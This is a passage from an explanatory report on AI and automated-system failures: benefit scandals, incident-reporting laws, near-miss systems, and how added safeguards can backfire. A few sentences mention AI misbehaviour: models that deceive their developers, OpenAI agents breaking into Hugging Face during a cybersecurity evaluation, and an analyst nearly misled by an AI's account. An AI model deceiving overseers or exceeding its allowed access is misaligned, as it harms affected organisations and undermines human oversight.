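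The authority's own objections procedure was slow and not independent of the officials who had made the original decision. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman reported on several hundred families whose benefits the authority had stopped as a group. The Ombudsman recommended compensation, but officials and ministers treated the affair as an isolated case. It took almost two more years, and persistent questions from journalists and members of parliament, before the responsible minister accepted that it was not isolated.

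The authority also labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, which barred them from repayment plans they could afford. A later random check found that 94% of these labels were unjustified by current standards, because the authority had no clear evidence, hadn't properly recorded its reason or hadn't told the parents what it was. Parents who weren't told the reason could hardly appeal against it. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a second parliamentary inquiry found that those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice". When the inquiry reported in February 2024, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

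### Simple rules and learned models

Robodebt and MiDAS both went wrong through simple rules. The Royal Commission described the Australian automation as "a system of business rules" that was "extremely rigid" (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The Dutch repayment demands came from officials applying a harsh interpretation of the law. The Dutch tax authority also used a machine-learning model to choose which applications staff should check, and the country's data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

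Most of the lessons about appeals also apply to machine learning, because an unread notice or a buried ruling does the same damage whatever kind of program made the decision. But a learned model's decisions can be harder to explain. An official can state an averaging rule in one sentence, but may not be able to say why a model gave a parent a high risk score. Other victims are also harder to find. Once a tribunal has rejected averaging, a department can search its records for every debt that depended on it, but knowing that a model wrongly flagged one parent isn't enough to identify the others it wrongly flagged. To find similar cases and have someone re-examine them, the agency would need to have kept the inputs, the score and the model version for every decision.

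### Turning single cases into a change

Australia has tried to connect individual appeals to the problems in the system that cause them. Kyrou, the judge who led the old tribunal and now leads its replacement, describes five reforms. The new tribunal's leaders must look for systemic problems and report them to ministers. A senior panel can take cases that raise important issues, and other members must consider its rulings in similar cases. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and it must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. A revived review council can investigate wider problems and report to parliament.

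Kyrou, who is responsible for making these rules work, believes that the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017 if they had been in force. He acknowledges that an agency can still avoid a ruling by settling an awkward case before the panel decides it. Agencies have an incentive to do this because paying one determined claimant costs much less than changing the rule for everybody.

The Royal Commission also wanted the welfare departments to track important tribunal rulings and report them to senior officials. It recommended a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, which might have made it harder to withhold the legal advice. An agency could add its own rule, such as suspending a type of decision once ten appeals against it have succeeded on the same ground. Ten successful appeals justify checking a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed, even though they don't prove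 that most decisions are wrong.

### Duties to report incidents

A tribunal can change only the system in the case before it. Incident reporting is meant to warn others about the problem, and several governments now require AI companies to do it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk systems |
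| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Depends on the delayed rules for high-risk systems |

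The two American laws cover very different errors from the ones in this section. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A benefits system that falsely accused 40,000 people of fraud wouldn't qualify, even if it ran on a frontier model, though it could in Europe if it breached laws protecting fundamental rights.

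A 72-hour reporting deadline may allow enough time to warn others about a stolen model but too little to find out why an agent misbehaved, so a regulator that gets an early report also needs a later, fuller one. Deadlines also don't help with errors that the company hasn't noticed. Anthropic took weeks to establish that its servers were misrouting requests, and a 72-hour deadline wouldn't have shortened that search.

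*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way for governments to gather evidence about AI risks before they write stricter rules. California still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and to decide how officials will sort the reports. In September the governor ordered state agencies to recommend ways to expand incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On 18 November he announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

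### Voluntary reports and near misses

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, covers a much wider range of errors. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a news story, and editors group the stories about one event into a single entry. A hospital that wants to buy a triage system can search the database for failures of similar products. But the entries are only as good as the news reports they rely on, and the company involved has no duty to add the test results or server records that would explain what happened.

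Airlines collect reports of near misses that journalists seldom hear about. In 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System two years later. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send accounts of near misses and other hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns and alert the aviation authority or the manufacturer. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

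This arrangement gives people a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else may have seen. AI has no equivalent on that scale. An analyst who nearly caused the interception of a Chinese ship by trusting an AI's account, or a nurse who caught a dangerous recommendation just in time, could describe how the error got through, but might keep quiet if the report went straight to their employer. Companies also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, so a confidential system run by a body with no power to punish would probably collect more reports of near misses than a regulator could. Cases of serious harm would still have to go to the regulator, or companies could use confidentiality to hide them.

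### Why counts of reports mislead

The number of reports depends on several things besides the error rate:

reports = uses × error rate × share noticed × share reported

Suppose people use a chatbot a million times a month and it makes an error in 2 of every 1,000 uses. Users notice 10% of the errors and report 5% of those they notice, so the company gets 10 reports a month. A year later, the error rate has halved, but use has quadrupled, and news coverage has led people to report 10% of the errors they notice. The company now gets 40 reports a month, although the chatbot makes only twice as many errors in total and half as many per use.

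A falling count can be equally misleading, because people may stop reporting if they never get an answer. In the Sydney study of prescribing errors, the hospital with more incident reports had the lower error rate. Counts of medical device recalls have the same weakness. News-based databases are also more likely to include deaths, famous companies and strange stories than small payments lost by thousands of people. When New York's law takes effect in January, regulators will probably receive more reports even if AI systems are no more dangerous than in December.

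To measure an error rate, an organisation has to check a random sample of outputs, as the Dutch government did with its labels. Reports are better for discovering kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, and a single detailed report can be enough.

### Do shared reports prevent repeats?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from hospitals. In 1998 the body that accredits most American hospitals reviewed ten deaths in which staff had given patients potassium chloride by mistake. In eight of them, staff had injected the concentrated form, which can stop the heart. The accreditor advised hospitals to stop keeping the concentrate on wards, many did, and it later received far fewer reports of such deaths. Counts of reports are an imperfect measure, but hospitals are less likely to overlook a death than a minor error. Removing the concentrate also made the mistake physically difficult,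 so prevention didn't depend on every nurse remembering the warning.

Aviation has become much safer since it began sharing reports of near misses, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reports.

For AI, nobody seems to have measured whether incident reports prevent repeats, and some prominent cases are discouraging. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* made news around the world in 2023, yet hundreds of others later filed documents citing invented cases. Michigan stopped using its MiDAS system for fully automated fraud decisions in August 2015, a year before Australia launched its own version of income averaging online nationwide. Australian officials could have learned from a shared report on MiDAS that averaging produces false debts for people who work only part of the year, but their own lawyers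 had already warned them about averaging in December 2014.

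## How added safeguards can reduce safety

Safety researchers have long warned that adding checks, an obvious remedy after a failure, can backfire. An added safeguard can interfere with the rest of the system or lead people to take less care. A long list of safeguards can also reassure managers even when people have got used to the warning signs, the audits are mainly for show, or one deadline has weakened every check at once.

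### Safeguards that interfere with each other

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he concluded that accidents are inevitable in some technologies because their parts affect one another in ways nobody can fully predict and trouble spreads faster than people can understand it. A new safety device adds another part, which can break, mislead the operators or set off another failure. In 1990, James Reason similarly worried that elaborate defences make a plant "opaque" to its operators, who spend most of their time watching automatic systems.

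In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects computers from attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) mention this case in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters. Tests of AI can also do damage. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

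Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, argues that an accident can happen even when nothing breaks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced brief, harmless signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers expected. The software interpreted these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. Every part met its specification, so testing the parts separately would have found nothing wrong. A backup computer running the same software would have shut down the engines too.

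Two working safeguards can also contradict each other. In 2002 two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller told one crew to descend while their onboard collision warning system signalled them to climb. That crew followed the controller. The other crew followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Similarly, if a privacy filter in the invented hospital removed patient numbers from the score log, the complaints office could no longer trace a delay to the model. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem when its privacy rules made faults harder to reproduce.

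Leveson and colleagues nevertheless reject Perrow's conclusion that such accidents are inevitable. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated as much simpler, has always been dangerous. Engineers can choose how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Some safeguards, such as plugs that fit only the right socket, even make a system simpler.

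Perrow's argument therefore supports examining how a new check will interact with existing ones, but it does little to justify rejecting all new checks. After Überlingen, aviation authorities clarified that pilots must follow the onboard system when its instructions conflict with a controller's, which resolved the conflict without adding another device.

### More guards, less care

After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan explained how this could make the plants less secure. One of the extra guards might be working for the attackers. Each guard might take less care because others were on duty, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who felt well protected might take bigger risks, which he called overcompensation.

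Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how much less careful each guard becomes. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compared this with milder assumptions. The table gives the effectiveness of the whole force, if the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently:

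| Guards | Everyone loses 15 percentage points per extra guard | Everyone becomes 15% less effective per extra guard | Everyone becomes 5% less effective per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the third guard does slightly more harm than good. Under the mildest assumption, extra guards soon add little but do no harm. Nobody had published data showing which assumption was realistic, though Bunn doubted that effectiveness would collapse with only six guards, since many sites employ far more. Extra guards could also make each guard more effective. Some American guards said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned. They might stay and fight if they had more colleagues.

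A later computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can't show how real guards behave. Bunn suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage, but the guards know when a test is under way and are least likely to slack off then.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have better data on people who check each other's work. Children's hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a child gets it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at one such hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

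The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but it was independent for only 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5% of the doses, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a calculation. Double-checking made no clear difference to errors on these doses. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check as without one (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the true effect could be anything from a useful reduction to a modest increase.

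This fits Sagan's idea that people rely on one another, but doesn't prove it, because the observers didn't measure how hard the nurses tried. Even an attentive second nurse could have missed errors after hearing the first nurse's answer. The study included so few independent checks that it provides almost no evidence of how well independent checking works.

When the hospital let nurses decide whether to double-check a dose, they did so for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error on those doses were 29% lower than on the others. Perhaps people check more carefully when they see a reason to. But more careful nurses may have double-checked more often, which would make the checks look more effective than they were. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses double-checked.

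Other evidence on double-checking is mixed. In a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double-checking to a 30% lower risk of missed doses. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one, partly because most studies hadn't recorded whether the second check was independent.

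### Getting used to warning signs

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. A rubber ring was supposed to seal each joint, with a second ring as a backup. Leveson and colleagues explain that the first ring's failure led the second to fail, and that confidence in the backup helped convince managers that the shuttle would survive a launch in cold weather. Sagan calls a similar effect overcompensation.

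The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a slower process behind the decision to launch Challenger. In 1981, engineers first saw that hot gas had damaged a ring in a booster, which the design was not supposed to allow. That shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. They made the same judgement about more damage on later flights, until a fault that had once been alarming seemed routine. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The reviews took place and people mostly followed the rules, but each review started from what the previous one had accepted. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against launching in such cold weather, and managers overruled them.

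One disaster can't show how often gradually accepting known faults leads to harm. Engineers tolerate many small faults that never hurt anybody, and the shuttle might never have flown if NASA had waited to explain every anomaly. But NASA repeated the pattern with foam, which had struck the shuttle on many flights before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.

Comparing each result with a fixed limit can prevent some of this drift. In the invented hospital, the model normally flags 18 of the 30 sepsis cases in a month. Suppose the staff investigate only if the number falls by more than two from the month before. The model could flag 18, 16, 14, 12 and then 10 cases in successive months without anyone investigating. A fixed limit of 13 would prompt an investigation in the fourth month, when the count fell to 12. Staff can still change a fixed limit, but they have to do it openly and give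 a reason.

### Audits for show

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can turn into rituals. An auditor can check whether a hospital has a policy, a committee and signed forms more easily than whether it treats its patients well, so the hospital has a reason to put its effort into the forms. Managers and the public feel reassured, although the audit may have had no effect on the care.

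Kroll and colleagues argue that the documents AI developers write about their data and models can become a ritual. They point out that few researchers have tested whether these documents make systems safer. Appointing an official critic can become a ritual too. In experiments they cite, a person told to argue the opposite side had little effect on a group when the disagreement wasn't genuine.

Power describes how audits can go wrong, but doesn't measure how often they do. New York's Local Law 144 fits his description, since employers could comply without making a biased tool any fairer. The experiment in Gujarat is the best counterexample, because honest audits there led factories to pollute less. An audit is less likely to become a ritual if the auditors measure the result themselves instead of confirming that somebody else has a procedure for measuring it.

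### One deadline for every layer

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. It added software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new model without expensive simulator training. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the software had worked well on a military tanker. But the version on the MAX differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences. In both MAX crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the software.

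Design reviews, safety analysis, certification and pilot training were all meant to protect the passengers. But the same commercial pressure affected all of them, partly because Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work. Suppose that three checks each miss 20% of errors in a normal week and 60% in a rushed one. Even if the checks are otherwise independent, 0.8% of errors will get past all three in the normal week and 22% in the rushed one.

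Reason explained in 1990 why production tends to win when it conflicts with safety. Spending on speed brings quick, visible results, while spending on safety mostly brings an absence of accidents, which might have happened anyway. Managers who hear of a bad safety record may also reassure themselves by listing the safeguards they have installed. Under pressure, people can even change the test. Kroll and colleagues report that an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. Its risk staff then changed the assumptions in their model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

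Layers of oversight outside a company's control can still work. After the second 737 MAX crash, China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Their regulators didn't have the American regulator's close relationship with Boeing. The groundings probably prevented further deaths, but they came only after two crashes.

### Does the Swiss cheese model assume bad luck?

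Kroll and colleagues think AI developers are repeating many of these mistakes. They criticise developers for treating good test scores as proof of safety, rushing products to market, ignoring bad news and leaving users to catch errors. They argue that a test does little good if managers routinely launch products that fail it. Their examples show that these habits can contribute to disasters, but they don't show how often companies with the same habits avoid them.

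They also describe the Swiss cheese model as an outdated view of accidents "in which failure is assumed to be random". If that description were right, the model would be a poor guide to AI, because one deadline or one blind spot can make several checks fail at once. Leveson has similarly complained that the model treats the defences as independent.

Reason's own account doesn't support this reading. In 2000 he wrote that "far from being random, mishaps tend to fall into recurrent patterns". He traced many holes to latent conditions such as time pressure, understaffing and fatigue, which come from decisions by managers and designers. A single decision to cut staff could weaken several defences at once. Chance plays a part in the model because nobody can predict exactly when an unusual event will meet these weaknesses, but people can find and remove the causes of the weaknesses.

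The misunderstanding is easy to explain. Perneger wrote in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) that the holes "open and close at random", whereas Reason had written only that they keep opening, shutting and moving. Reason's drawing from 2000 also leaves out the distinction between active failures and latent conditions, although the accompanying article explains it.

In *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) defend Reason's Swiss cheese model, partly because they found that critics had concentrated on one drawing of it and neglected the versions he published in the 1990s. A 1993 version has a separate arrow to show that management decisions can directly weaken the defences. Larouzee and Le Coze also suggest that some critics had academic reputations to make or rival methods to sell. Even if so, that doesn't make the criticisms wrong, and Reason earned money from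 consulting too.

The defence of Reason's Swiss cheese model is convincing about what he meant, but less so about how people use the model. When Perneger showed the drawing without its labels to health professionals who were comfortable with the model, only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Reason accepted that no experiment could disprove the model. It is a picture for thinking about accidents, and it can't be used to calculate how often the holes will line up.

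Kroll and colleagues are therefore wrong about Reason's theory, but right to warn against treating layers as independent. They could have stressed more that the drawing gives no hint that adding a slice can enlarge the holes in the others, as when a second nurse makes the first less careful. The drawing is also static, so it can't show the slow drift that Vaughan described. According to Safeguard's *Pure Reason*, Reason once added a mouse nibbling at one of the layers.

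### Organisations that rarely fail

From the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley and the University of Michigan studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including American nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. These organisations worked under pressure with dangerous technology, yet had very few serious accidents, far fewer than they would have had if complex systems were bound to fail.

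The researchers Reason describes found that staff expected errors, rehearsed for them and tried to imagine new ones. In an emergency, the people who knew most about the problem took charge, whatever their rank. When something small went wrong, they looked for a wider weakness instead of just repairing the fault. Reason adds in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* that these organisations praise or even reward people who report their own mistakes.

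Leveson and colleagues doubt that other organisations can copy this success. The researchers who studied the successful organisations chose them because they were safe, so they couldn't tell whether less safe ones had the same habits. The organisations also understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly. Safety was often their main purpose, or at least didn't compete with it. An aircraft carrier in peacetime, for example, can cancel a training flight in bad weather without giving up much. AI companies have few of these advantages, since they release new models every few months and can't fully explain how the models work.

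A 1983 study that Reason cites partly answers the complaint about how the researchers chose their cases, because it compared safe companies with unsafe ones that were otherwise similar. The best predictor of safety was how much top managers cared about it, and the second best was a good system for collecting safety information. An AI company can adopt both, even if its models change every month.

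Flying became much safer as airlines and regulators added many safeguards. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. Extra safeguards therefore can't usually make flying more dangerous. But engines, training and weather forecasts improved too, and the overall figure doesn't show which safeguards helped.

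### Choosing and removing checks

These objections are mostly arguments for choosing checks more carefully. A few different checks are often better than many similar ones, because they are less likely to miss the same errors and leave people more time for each. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, found that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation detected more errors than units that double-checked every drug. The units weren't assigned at random, so other differences between them could explain this. But the survey also cites advice from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices to double-check selectively, so that the check doesn't become a ritual.

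One named person should be responsible for each check, since people are more likely to relax when everyone shares responsibility. That person also needs the time, information and power to do the job, or naming them only settles who will be blamed. When an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise her. Kroll and colleagues describe such a person as a "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who takes the blame when a whole system fails.

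Someone close to the work should be able to stop it, but stopping is sometimes dangerous. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranked sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because there is little other traffic, so aborting is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from another runway. A company can usually postpone a chatbot update safely, as OpenAI could have done with GPT-4o. Switching off a sepsis model at night is riskier if the nurses depend on it, so the hospital needs a backup plan before it gives anyone the power to switch it off.

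Managers may still overrule the person who wants to stop. Google's engineers reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how much failure they will tolerate. Kroll and colleagues explain that once a service has used up this "error budget", its team stops launching new features and works on reliability. Senior managers can still override the rule, but Google deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review. This works partly because breakdowns cost Google money. Where an error mainly hurts other people, a regulator may need to hold the company to its agreed limit.

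Finally, organisations should remove checks that catch nothing. Suppose a check takes 6.4 minutes, like the nurses' double-check, and has found no errors in 1,000 outputs. By the rule of three, it probably catches fewer than three errors per 1,000, so staff would spend at least 36 hours checking for each error caught. That much work could be worthwhile to prevent an error that might kill a child, but not to prevent a misspelled name.

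A check that catches nothing may be useless, or there may be nothing to catch. Planting some errors is a good way to find out which. If reviewers notice most of them, real errors are probably rare, and the organisation can check a small random sample instead. If they notice almost none, it should redesign or replace the check. A hospital that still isn't sure could drop the check on a few randomly chosen wards and compare their errors with those on the others. This wouldn't work for safeguards such as emergency shutdown systems, which protect against very rare disasters, because a result might take decades. Organisations can test those with drills, as nuclear plants do with mock attacks.
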